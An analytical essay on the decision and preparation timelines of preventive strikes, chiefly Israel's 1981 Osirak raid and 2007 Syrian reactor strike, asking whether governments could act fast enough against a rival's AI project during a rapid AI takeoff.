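# How long governments take to decide on and carry out preventive strikes, and whether an AI takeoff would leave them that long

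## What is being timed: from first warning to strike

In a preventive strike, a government attacks a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from gaining a dangerous capability. The best-known cases concern nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Each time, the attacking government had to notice the danger, decide to use force, and get its weapons to the target before it was too late for bombing to help.

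Since 2025, some analysts have discussed similar attacks on artificial intelligence projects. They worry that one country might build AI so capable that others could never catch up, and that a frightened rival might try to stop it by force. A reactor takes years to build, but some forecasts put the critical stretch of AI development at a year or much less. A government that takes six months to decide whether to strike a reactor could well be too slow to stop an AI project, though perhaps it would decide faster if it had less time.

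### Why prevention leaves room for delay

A preemptive strike forestalls an enemy attack that leaders believe is imminent. Public debate often confuses preemption with prevention. In 2002, President George W. Bush promised to act "preemptively" even where "uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategist Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, considers that prevention rather than preemption.

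Gray distinguishes preemption from prevention largely by who picks the date. In preemption the enemy has already decided on war, and the defender can only hit first or absorb the blow and hit back. Both superpowers planned for this during the Cold War, with nuclear forces ready to launch on unambiguous warning, and their leaders would have had very little time to decide. The classic test for preemption comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who in 1842 faulted Britain for its 1837 attack on the Caroline, a steamboat carrying men and arms to rebels in Upper Canada. Webster would accept such an attack only where the necessity was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

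A government considering a preventive strike has plenty of time to deliberate. Gray calls preventive war "a war of discretion" because the danger lies in the future, so leaders can choose whether to act now, later or never. He quotes the American statesman Elihu Root, who claimed in 1914 that any state may step in before "it will be too late" to defend itself. Gray finds this sensible but says it is no longer preemption. Root's principle also sets a deadline, and people whose deadline is months or years away tend to use the time.

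Governments have decent reasons to wait. Diplomacy, economic pressure or bribery might work, or the rival's government might change. The forecast might also be wrong, and Gray thinks error is more likely the more distant the danger is. He recalls a fashionable theory in the early 1990s that Japan would be America's next great enemy. A government that strikes very early may never find out whether it needed to. Waiting gives it more information but less time to act on it.

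Gray argues that many pleas for more diplomacy are really attempts to stall. He also reads "last resort" in an unusual way, to mean that leaders must expect the other instruments to fail but need not have tried each of them first. On that reading, a government could decide on a preventive strike quite fast. Many politicians might not want to, though, and Gray himself remarks that those eager to avoid war never lack excuses, or even good reasons, for putting it off.

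In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Levy traces the preventive motive to leaders' fear that their state is losing military power relative to a rising adversary. He hypothesizes that the motive's strength depends on, among other things, how fast they expect to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a future war is. If Levy is right, a government that foresaw a sudden collapse of its position would feel more pressure to act than one facing a slow decline, and the slow pace of some older cases would be a poor guide to how it would behave.

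### The four stages

*Recognition time* runs from the first sign of a threat that an intelligence service could have detected to the leaders' acceptance that the threat is real. If the service misses that sign, this stage lasts longer. It also lasts longer when leaders want more proof. The time a prime minister spends waiting for a second independent source counts, even if waiting is the right decision. Gray argues that intelligence for a preventive strike must be very good but only has to be "good enough", because a government that insists on perfect knowledge will never act.

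*Decision time* runs from that acceptance to the final order to strike. It includes arguments among ministers, consultations with allies and any diplomacy the government tries first. It also includes *authorization*, the approval by a cabinet, legislature or head of government that law or custom requires before the state uses force. Authorization and the final order can fall on different days, because a cabinet may approve an attack in principle and leave the date to the prime minister. Decision time then runs until someone orders the forces to go.

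*Preparation time* is the time a government needs to get the intelligence, weapons, plans, forces and training that the strike requires. Leaders may be sure that a plant is dangerous long before anyone knows where to aim or how thick its roof is. This stage varies in length more than the others, because much of the work can be done early. Armed forces sometimes have a *standing plan*, which is a strike plan kept ready against a named target before any decision to use it. Where such a plan exists, only the work that remains when leaders accept the threat adds to the delay.

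*Execution time* runs from the launch of forces to impact. For aircraft and missiles, it is usually hours or minutes, and it rarely determines whether a strike comes in time.

These four stages must fit within the *strike window*, the time from the first detectable sign to the last date on which a strike would still achieve its purpose. Root's "too late" is the end of this window. Leaders do not know the end date when they decide, so they have to guess it from what they know of the rival's programme. They may strike in haste if they guess too early a date, or miss their chance if they guess too late a date.

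### A test for whether a strike can come in time

If a government goes through the stages one after another, it can strike in time when

recognition + decision + preparation + execution ≤ strike window.

Often, though, the armed forces prepare while the politicians are still arguing. Then only the longer of those two stages counts, and the condition becomes

recognition + the longer of decision and preparation + execution ≤ strike window.

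In an invented case, a satellite first photographs a suspicious building on day 0, and after day 90 destroying the building would achieve nothing because the rival will have moved what matters elsewhere. The threatened government needs 30 days to accept that the danger is real, 20 days to decide, 45 days to prepare and 1 day to carry out the attack. If it takes these steps in sequence, the strike comes on day 96, six days too late. If the air force starts preparing on the day leaders accept the threat, the 20 days of deciding overlap with the preparation, and the strike comes on day 76, with two weeks to spare.

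In the same example, speeding up a stage helps only if that stage is delaying the strike. Suppose the cabinet halves its deliberations from 20 days to 10. In the sequential case, the total falls to 86 days, and the strike happens in time. In the parallel case, the total doesn't change, because the crews are still training. If the government instead has a standing plan that cuts preparation to 5 days, and the cabinet takes the original 20, the parallel total falls to 30 + 20 + 1 = 51 days, and the cabinet's deliberations are again the source of delay.

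If the window is 40 days, even those 51 days are too many. The government could still strike in time by deciding immediately, since 30 + 5 + 1 = 36. With a 30-day window it would be too late however quickly it decided and prepared, because it would spend all 30 days establishing that the threat was real.

Preparing early is risky because troop movements and rehearsals can tip off the target. Ministers who are still undecided may also refuse to let the generals prepare before a decision is made. So the parallel formula describes how quickly a government can act if it is willing to accept those risks, and some governments will take closer to the time the sequential formula gives.

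### Elapsed time and minimum time

Historians can measure *elapsed time*, how long a government took to act. *Minimum time*, the shortest time in which that government could have acted, is more useful for judging whether an AI takeoff would leave governments long enough, but nobody observes it directly.

Elapsed time is an upper limit on minimum time, and the minimum can be much shorter. Suppose the government in the example had a window of 365 days instead of 90. It might spend the spring on diplomacy and strike on day 300, although it could have struck on day 76. Treating the 300 days as the time such decisions require would overestimate it by a factor of about four.

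Subtracting idle time can give a closer estimate of the minimum. This includes weeks when the aircraft were ready but no order came, and weeks when a leader put off an attack for reasons unrelated to readiness. The result may not be reliable, though, because some of the waiting gave doubtful ministers time to be persuaded or an ally time to consent. A cabinet with only a week might decide in time but reject the strike.

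Short records mislead in the other direction. A three-day gap between a leader's order and an attack shows how fast a government can act once the plan is written, the weapon built and the crews trained, which may have taken many years. It is weak evidence of how fast a government could act if it had to start from nothing, against a kind of target that nobody has attacked before.

### Why a rival's AI project might become a target

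An *AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. When AI systems drive the takeoff by improving AI faster and faster, it is usually called an *intelligence explosion*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and whose owners make 10,000 copies of it. Even if all this labour made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. The tenfold figure is illustrative, and estimates of how long a takeoff would last differ widely. At that rate, though, a rival would make five years' worth of progress while a government deliberated for six months.

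A rival ultimately fears a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could prevail over all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a demanding version of the term, in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and stay in that position indefinitely. A foreign government that expected the United States to gain such an advantage might fear for its country's survival. If that fear were strong enough, it might even risk nuclear war to prevent the United States from gaining the advantage.

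Hendrycks and his co-authors think that merely pursuing such a lead could tempt rivals to strike while they still can. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They expect states to threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller also treats preventive attack as the route to war most closely tied to the AI race. The possible targets he lists include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them, and the means range from missiles to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble following a rival's progress precisely,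 and he argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. A government might therefore accept a threat that does not exist, or doubt a real one until its chance to strike has passed.

There are serious reasons to think that no such window would open. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher without being able to run a realistic test beforehand, and even a near-perfect missile defence would leave the victim other ways of delivering a bomb. Fearon adds that turning an idea for a weapon into one that can be used takes time for engineering, production and training, however capable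 the AI that produced the idea. If he is right, a rival's AI could advance rapidly within months while the military danger took much longer to arrive. That delay would help a slow government only if a strike in the interval could still do some good, for instance by destroying the factories. It would help very little if the rival had already copied its AI to places that nobody could find.

Patell and Guest likewise doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. They say a worried government might be unsure whether such an advantage can exist, whether the United States is on course for it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy other states. A cabinet could argue about each of these questions. The argument might end in restraint, which Patell and Guest hope to make more likely, but it would take time either way.

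Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of expert opinion on how likely an attack is, and researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, at the low end. Two of those researchers, Burdette and Demelash, judge in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The deadline depends on the motive. A state that is behind must act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, while a state that already has AGI must act before another state gets it, and could use its own AGI to help plan the attack.

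## Osirak, 1978 to 1981: a cabinet vote, then more than half a year of waiting

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad that was probably weeks or months from starting up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet had approved an attack in principle the previous October, and the air force seems to have caused very little of the delay of more than seven months that followed.

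### Trying to stop the reactor by other means

France agreed to sell Iraq the reactor in 1975, partly to secure oil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012). The deal would give Iraq two possible routes to a bomb. The fuel was uranium enriched to about 93 per cent, which is weapons-grade. The reactor would also produce plutonium, which Iraq could extract in a shielded laboratory it was buying from Italy.

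According to Ford (2005), *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israeli Foreign Minister Yigal Alon raised the draft sale in Paris in April 1975, and that October Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin asked Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, to obstruct it. Israeli leaders therefore took months to recognize the danger, or perhaps a year if Israeli intelligence could have detected Saddam Hussein's first approach to the French in 1974.

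Israel then approached France about a dozen times, and also approached Italy, West Germany and Iran. Its main technical request was that France supply Iraq with "caramel", a fuel enriched to only 20 to 30 per cent. The French replied that caramel was untested and that Iraq hadn't ordered it. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor's core at a French plant just before shipment, and the French suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Time's *Attack – and Fallout* (1981) put the resulting delay at two years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine put it at six months. The first weapons-grade uranium reached Iraq in June 1980.

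In July 1980 Israeli ministers publicly called for a campaign to alert world opinion, and a senior official told a German newspaper that Israel could not sit idle until an Iraqi bomb fell on it. On 17 July Begin, just out of hospital, spent a whole meeting with the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, on his fear of an Iraqi bomb. He asked President Carter to stop further uranium shipments before it was "too late". Lewis warned Washington that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly from the air, as he recalled in a cable two days after the raid, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981). The raid came less than five months after that period ended, and would have fallen within it if Israel had kept to its first date.

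### The estimate and the October vote

By September 1980 the ministers responsible for defence were discussing an attack. Time reports that they met partly because of an intelligence estimate that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. At a cabinet meeting on 14 October, Begin favoured force but wanted more talks with the French and the Americans. Shortly afterwards Israel's ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting, and by the end of October the cabinet had decided in principle to destroy the reactor. Historians usually give the vote as ten to six.

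The intelligence was less certain than those numbers suggest. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *That Israeli raid on the Iraqi reactor*, from June 1981, France planned to send uranium in batches of 12 kilograms, to keep each below the roughly 20 needed for a bomb, and to irradiate it first so that it would be dangerous to handle. The first batch had gone to Iraq in June 1980. If France was following that plan, the figure of 30 kilograms was much too high, but Israel doubted that France would follow it. Estimates of how soon Iraq could have a bomb ranged from one or two years to five or ten, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*.

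In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that American and Israeli experts differed only slightly on when Iraq could explode a device, but that Washington had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build one and believed that it wanted the option. Begin's public case was weaker still. JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics* reported that, after the raid, Israeli military experts said they knew nothing of the secret underground bomb plant Begin had described, and that the Foreign Ministry told its missions to stop using a warlike quotation from Saddam. So ministers had good evidence that the programme exceeded Iraq's civilian needs, but poor evidence of when, or whether, it would produce a bomb.

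Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, opposed the attack, as did the interior minister, Yosef Burg, and the education minister, Zevulun Hammer. They feared it would damage relations with the United States. Other opponents thought that even a successful strike would only postpone the problem. The heads of Mossad and Military Intelligence also opposed the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post. A less trustworthy, unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare names them as Yitzhak Hofi and Yehoshua Sagi and adds that Yadin threatened to resign.

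Begin had several advantages. Defence Minister Ezer Weizman, who had turned against the idea, resigned in 1980, and Begin took over the ministry himself. Ford thinks this made the decision easier to carry through and reduced the dissent the cabinet heard. Begin had the backing of Ariel Sharon, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan. He also made an emotional appeal to the Holocaust, in which his parents had died. It probably helped that he asked for a decision in principle, because a doubtful minister could lose that vote and still object to each proposed date, as Yadin later did.

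### A deadline set by the fuel

Begin wanted to strike before the reactor was "hot", meaning loaded with fuel and running, so his deadline was the reactor's start-up rather than the arrival of an Iraqi bomb. Bombing a running reactor would scatter the intensely radioactive material that builds up inside it, and Baghdad was only 12 miles away. Begin said after the raid that attacking a hot reactor would have hurt hundreds of thousands of people there, and Time quotes him as saying he would never have proposed it.

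In the autumn of 1980, Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start up between July and November 1981. Two more reports, in May 1981, gave the first week of July. Begin later gave the first week of either July or September. The raid therefore came three or four weeks before the earliest of these dates, and perhaps several months before the reactor would actually have started.

Lewis was dismayed by the raid, but he thought Begin's claim of a very narrow window had "credibility". American officials agreed that the reactor could run as soon as the remaining fuel arrived. Lewis added that one first had to accept Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one, two or three years was an intolerable risk.

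Israel had to strike Osirak well before the threat would have matured, because bombing it later would have done much more harm. A government less worried about Iraqi civilians or foreign opinion would have had longer, as would one whose target stood in empty desert. Israel could also judge fairly well how close the deadline was by watching fuel deliveries and the movements of foreign technicians.

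Begin also had a political deadline, an election in June 1981. In May he trailed the Labor leader, Shimon Peres, who he believed would never order the strike. Ford calls domestic politics Begin's main motive. That is hard to reconcile with Begin's original date for the attack, November 1980. The election may explain why he would not let the date slip past June, but he had wanted to bomb the reactor for much longer.

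### Aircraft, range and training

Military preparation started years before the vote. In 1977 Weizman asked the air force's David Ivry to plan and practise an attack at a range of more than 650 nautical miles. Ivry used test flights to find out how far loaded F-4 Phantoms could go, and concluded that such a mission was very risky but not impossible. Tentative planning for a strike on Osirak followed in 1978, and the next year the Israelis began a "combat file" on the site. They had obtained the reactor's engineering blueprints, so they could work out exactly where the core sat and how strong the dome above it was.

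The planners considered sending commandos, as Israel had done to free hostages at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976. Helicopters and transport aircraft would have had to carry well over 200 people more than 1,000 kilometres and back. The planners expected casualties and doubted that so many people could keep the secret. The failure of a similar American operation in Iran in April 1980 discouraged them further.

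Israel's Skyhawks and Kfirs could not reach Osirak and return without refuelling, and its Phantoms barely could. The F-16 had the range, but Israel got it in time only by luck. Its F-16s were due in 1982, after the reactor's expected start-up, but the fall of the shah cancelled an Iranian order and Israel took earlier deliveries, which began in July 1980. Time magazine reported that tests showed an F-16 with extra fuel tanks could just complete the 1,300-mile round trip if nobody attacked it and it made only one bombing run.

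The planners chose unguided bombs because guided ones depended on the weather and forced pilots to fly a steady course. They calculated that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor and that 16 well-aimed bombs gave a 99 per cent chance of success, so eight aircraft would carry two each. Crews rehearsed on a full-scale model in the Sinai and flew long, low-level exercises. The crews learned their target only after months of training, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid that destroyed Iraq's would-be nuclear reactor* (2021).

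### Iran's raid and the abandoned dates

Iran bombed the site before Israel did, sending two Phantoms at dawn on 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran–Iraq War. Eyewitnesses described two bombs hitting the reactor dome and bouncing off, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday: When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012), while the CIA reported damage only to secondary buildings. The raid's main effect was to frighten away the French and Italian technicians for several months.

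The day before, Lewis's embassy had reported hints that Israel might use the war as cover for its own strike. Lewis later became convinced that Israel had planned a strike and called it off when the Iranians attacked. He had no proof, but if he was right, the Israeli air force thought it could carry out the strike in September 1980, before the cabinet had voted and barely two months after the first F-16s arrived. Iran may also have helped Israel with reconnaissance photographs taken on 30 November, but the only sources for this are unconfirmed Iranian accounts.

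Israel dropped its first known attack date, in November 1980, because the French technicians had left and it assumed that work on the reactor would stop indefinitely. When they returned, the government chose a date in February 1981, then cancelled it after Yadin repeated his objections. It dropped another date in March without disclosing why. In May the ministerial committee let Begin pick the date himself. Peres, who knew of the plan, then urged him to wait, because Peres's friend François Mitterrand was likely to become president of France and had promised to remove the reactor's military potential. Begin postponed the strike again, from 8, 10 or 17 May depending on the account. Once elected, Mitterrand concluded that the existing contract bound him.

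The next date chosen was 31 May. The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (2021) describes a note in which Eitan told Ivry to delay the strike by a week, because Begin was to meet President Anwar Sadat of Egypt on 4 June. By then an opposition politician had heard about the plan from Weizman, so waiting had become riskier. On 5 June Begin ordered the attack for 7 June. Eitan's note shows that the army had already settled on that day, so the decision took longer than the two days between the order and the attack.

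The aircraft took off at 3:55 p.m. Israeli time on 7 June and began bombing about 100 minutes later. Begin's military aide had invited each minister to Begin's home for 5 p.m., and each thought he was the only guest. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (Kroeger, 1981) reported that most of the "incredulous" ministers learned only then that the bombers were on their way.

The ministers' surprise on 7 June is compatible with the October vote. They had approved the destruction of the reactor, but by May it was up to Begin to choose the day, so they were surprised only that the attack had started. Many of them had heard of the plan, since JTA's *Behind the Headlines the Unofficial Information Network* describes Weizman lobbying several ministers against it. Accounts differ on whether the full cabinet or only its defence committee gave the October approval, so one or two ministers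 may not have known about it. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, had no official knowledge of the plan.

### Why Washington was surprised

American officials had been warning since 1979 that Israel might attack (National Security Archive, *CIA and U.S. diplomats warned in 1979-1980 that Israel might attack*, 2021). Lewis and Begin discussed the reactor repeatedly from July 1980, and Lewis promised that the United States would put pressure on France. After Carter lost the November election, the White House became reluctant to keep Begin informed, and Lewis said he could not work out why. He got permission to brief Begin once more, on 17 December, but had to report on it by private letter instead of cable. In it he asked for authority to update Begin every two or three months and urged that someone brief the incoming administration.

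Neither government pursued the talks. Lewis contacted Ronald Reagan's transition team himself, but the new administration lost or dismissed his warnings, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. The administration was still aware of the issue in April 1981, when, according to Ford, Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Begin that American efforts with France and Italy had failed. Yet nobody in Washington seems to have connected that failure with Begin's earlier threats. The raid came 172 days after the December meeting.

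Lewis suspected that the lapse contributed to Israel's decision. Begin may well have taken American silence for consent. Continued talks might not have saved the reactor, but they would have given Washington chances to ask for a delay. Begin had granted Peres's request for one only weeks earlier.

### Politics or preparation

Just over six years passed between the first protests in Paris and the order of 5 June 1981. For most of that time, the reactor was still under construction, and Israel opposed it through diplomacy while also planning military action.

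| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1974 to April 1975 | about a year at most |
| Diplomacy, sabotage and early planning | April 1975 to September 1980 | about 5 years 5 months |
| Ministers' autumn debate, up to the vote | September to October 1980 | 2 months at most |
| From the vote to the final order | October 1980 to 5 June 1981 | 217 to 233 days |
| From the final order to the attack | 5 to 7 June 1981 | 2 days |
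| Flight to the target | 7 June 1981 | about 100 minutes |
| Preparation, in parallel with the above | 1977 to November 1980 | 3 to 4 years |

The end date for preparation is an inference from the first planned attack date. The government dropped the November attack because of events at the reactor, and none of the later postponements with a known cause was caused by unready crews or aircraft. On that evidence, politics and diplomatic timing account for nearly all the delay after the vote. The extra months still helped the air force, which kept training and received more F-16s. A November raid might have relied on Phantoms or less practised pilots, and might have failed.

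If Israel had attacked in November, the strike would have come at most 46 days after the vote. That is a better guide to the minimum time than the seven months Israel actually took, but it applies to a government that had already spent three years preparing.

Ministers also had little reason to hurry. Military intelligence did not expect the reactor to start before July 1981, which left roughly 245 to 260 days after the vote, and Israel used about nine-tenths of them. If they had had only two months, Begin might have pushed the attack through by December, or Yadin and his allies might have blocked it because Begin had less time to wear them down.

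### What the raid bought

Ford estimates that the strike gave Israel at least five to ten years without an Iraqi nuclear threat, and France declined to sell Iraq a replacement reactor. But Ford concludes that the attack strengthened Saddam's desire for nuclear weapons and led him to pursue them differently. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) presents the stronger criticism that Iraq was already contained and that the raid spurred its programme.

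The National Security Archive found that France had secretly taken "preventive measures" to block an Iraqi weapons capability, which strengthens the critics' case. If those measures would have worked, Israel bombed a reactor that was much less dangerous than its ministers believed. But the ministers could hardly have waited to find out, because Begin believed it would be too late to bomb once the reactor was running.

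Striking early kept immediate casualties low. The raid killed one French technician and, by most counts, no more than ten Iraqis, and it released no radioactive cloud over Baghdad. But Ford argues that other governments learned from Osirak to harden, duplicate and conceal their nuclear sites, so later attackers would need better intelligence and gain less time by striking.

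## Syria's reactor, 2007: six months from proof to strike

Israel identified Syria's secret reactor in March 2007, when it was probably only months from starting up. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert learned of it on 8 March. In April he gave the evidence to the United States, and he asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. Bush did not refuse until July. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor just after midnight on 6 September, exactly 26 weeks after Olmert learned of it.

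### Five or six years without recognition

The reactor stood at al-Kibar, in Syria's remote eastern desert near the Euphrates. Spector and Cohen report in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* that the CIA dated the start of construction to 2001 and traced the design to Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for its own bombs. Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, published when Israel's military censor lifted its reporting ban in 2018, dates the building to around 2002 and the start of North Korean work inside it to 2004.

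President Bashar al-Assad believed Israel could listen to any phone call in Syria. He left the reactor project to General Muhammad Suleiman, who ran it outside the regular armed forces and sent his plans by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes. Even Syria's chief of staff knew nothing about the reactor, according to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, an interview with Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA in 2007.

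American agencies had some of the evidence. From 2001 the CIA collected scattered reports of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea. In 2004, according to Hayden's notes, American imagery analysts spotted the building and marked it "enigmatic" because they couldn't tell what it was for. That year the National Security Agency also intercepted messages from the area to North Korea, in a code the CIA could not break. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011) recall in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that Vice President Dick Cheney asked for years about North Korean nuclear officials travelling to Syria. Analysts acknowledged the trips but had little confidence that they meant nuclear cooperation.

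Israel started looking because its intelligence services had missed Libya's nuclear programme, which Libya gave up in 2003, and by 2004 some officials suspected Syria, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Military Intelligence noticed the reactor building in the summer of 2006. Mossad doubted that Syria could build a reactor, and Amos Yadlin, the head of Military Intelligence, had to press it repeatedly to investigate, according to the historian Ori Wertman, who described his interviews with the decision-makers in Middle East Forum's *Ori Wertman on the Inside Story of Israel's Destruction of Syria's Nuclear Reactor*.

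In early March 2007, Mossad agents entered the Vienna lodgings of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied the contents of his computer. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012) reports that they found about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the reactor building, some showing North Korean workers, but Ynet dates the first convincing pictures to 2006. Either way, Olmert heard about the reactor on 8 March, when Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, brought him the findings.

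If the construction was the first detectable sign, recognition took five or six years. Israel had noticed the building by the summer of 2006, and even measured from then, recognition took about eight months. Once Dagan had the photographs, he convinced the prime minister within days, but most of the strike window had already passed.

### Olmert waits for Washington

Olmert decided almost at once that the reactor had to be destroyed, but the order to attack came 181 days later. He spent the first 41 days on consultations in Israel, then waited 86 days for an American answer. After Bush refused, the Israeli cabinet took another 54 days to approve an attack.

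Olmert moved the important meetings from his office, where too many people could see who came and went, to his official residence. There he briefed the former prime ministers Shimon Peres, Ehud Barak and Benjamin Netanyahu one at a time, although Netanyahu was his main political rival. A separate group met on most Fridays from late March until early September. It included the defence minister, Amir Peretz, the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the heads of the intelligence services. Each member signed a secrecy agreement.

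Olmert wanted the Americans to carry out the attack. He told Wertman that an American strike would do more than an Israeli one to deter Iran from seeking nuclear weapons, and that Assad would be less likely to retaliate against it. On 18 April Peretz told Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, about the reactor while Gates was visiting Israel. Dagan then took the photographs to Washington and showed them to Hayden, Cheney and Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser.

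### The American review

Four years earlier, Bush had invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. He now told his intelligence chiefs that they had to be sure and that the news must not leak. Hayden saw that these instructions conflicted, because becoming surer meant showing the evidence to more people.

The CIA first looked for signs of forgery. Its experts had doubts about one photograph, in which the writing on a truck might have been altered, but accepted the rest. They built three-dimensional computer models from the pictures, which matched their other images. Two "red teams", groups assigned to challenge the main analysis, then examined the evidence independently, as Zenko describes in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. A private analyst with a security clearance, who did not know where the building was, concluded within a few days that it was a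 North Korean reactor. A group of CIA analysts had orders to prove that it was something else. They spent about a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of Assad's, but their best alternative was a fake reactor.

The red teams' speed suggests that a president in a hurry could have had a reliable answer on the reactor within a few weeks. Officials spent most of the 86 days deciding what to do about it. Hadley set up a committee of deputies to draw up options and gave it a deliberately dull name, the Drafting Committee. Its members could not put the options on any government computer or take papers out of the White House Situation Room. More senior officials met in Hadley's office on Tuesday afternoons.

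They found a problem with every option. If the United States reported the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, Assad could stall until the reactor was running. The CIA's deputy director thought sabotage was unlikely to work. Bush wrote in his memoir that the CIA and the military considered a covert raid too risky, according to Ynet's *Bush admits considered attack on Iran*. Stealth bombers could have got through Syria's air defences, but CIA analysts expected Assad to answer an open attack with war. The CIA came to favour an ultimatum. Washington would publish the photographs, give Syria a few days or weeks to dismantle the reactor, and bomb it if Syria refused. But the delay would have given Assad time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage.

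Only Cheney wanted an American strike. Elliott Abrams, a deputy national security adviser, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gates and Netanyahu* that only he preferred an Israeli one, and that Gates and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wanted to go to the IAEA and then the Security Council. Rice had lost faith in the Israeli army after it performed poorly against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. She also wanted to protect talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference.

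Bush heard the arguments on 17 June in the White House residence, where the meeting would not appear on his public schedule. Two days later Olmert came to Washington and asked him to lead the attack. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, from Yaakov Katz's history of the operation, Olmert warned that time was running out. He also said Israel would destroy the reactor if the United States did not. Bush promised an answer soon but did not hold his next meeting on the subject until 12 July.

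### The call of 13 July

On the morning of 13 July, Bush telephoned Olmert and told him that the United States would try diplomacy, backed by the threat of force. Abrams expected Olmert to ask for a day to think. Instead, according to recollections quoted in BBC Watch's *BBC claims US kept in the dark on 2007 Syrian nuclear reactor* (2013), Olmert immediately said that he could not accept this and that Israel would act. He added that the timing was a separate question and that he would not act hastily.

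The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* relays an Israeli television report that dates this call to 6 September, the day of the attack. The television report relied on Abrams, but Abrams himself dates the call to 13 July, nearly two months before the strike. Keinon (2012), in *Abrams*, also has him placing the refusal in July. The July date is almost certainly right, because Abrams remembers Bush calling from his desk in the Oval Office, and Bush was in Australia on 6 September. The September date would put the strike within hours of the American refusal and make Israel look much faster than it was.

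Bush did not try to stop Olmert. *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Katz's book, quotes Bush as saying, "We will not get in your way." The next day Gates complained that Israel was holding the United States hostage, but Bush told his staff to do nothing that would pre-empt the Israelis. Gates's account seems inconsistent. *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007* (Lobe, 2014) quotes his memoir as saying both that the United States had asked Israel not to attack Syria and that Bush had given Olmert a green light. Perhaps the request came before the call and Bush dropped it when Olmert objected.

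### What "low confidence" meant

At the June meeting Hayden had told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters for about ten years. He was fairly or very confident, depending on the account, that North Korea had built the reactor. But he had only low confidence that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme.

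In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), Hayden says he told Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because the CIA could think of no other use for it. The CIA still chose the cautious label because it had not found the other parts a weapons programme would need, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel or a team working on a warhead.

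The reason Bush gave Olmert for not striking was that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis found this baffling. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), he argues that failing to find a plutonium plant should not have reassured anyone, since Syria might have hidden it. He adds that the time to strike was before the reactor started, and that waiting could have left Syria with a running reactor if Israel had not acted.

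The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had worded his findings to discourage a strike. Hayden denies it. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) is closer to Woodward's view. It argues that after Iraq, the intelligence agencies would not support another big military operation based mainly on their own reporting. Abrams and his co-authors, who took part in the deliberations, say senior officials agreed early on about what Syria was doing and argued over policy.

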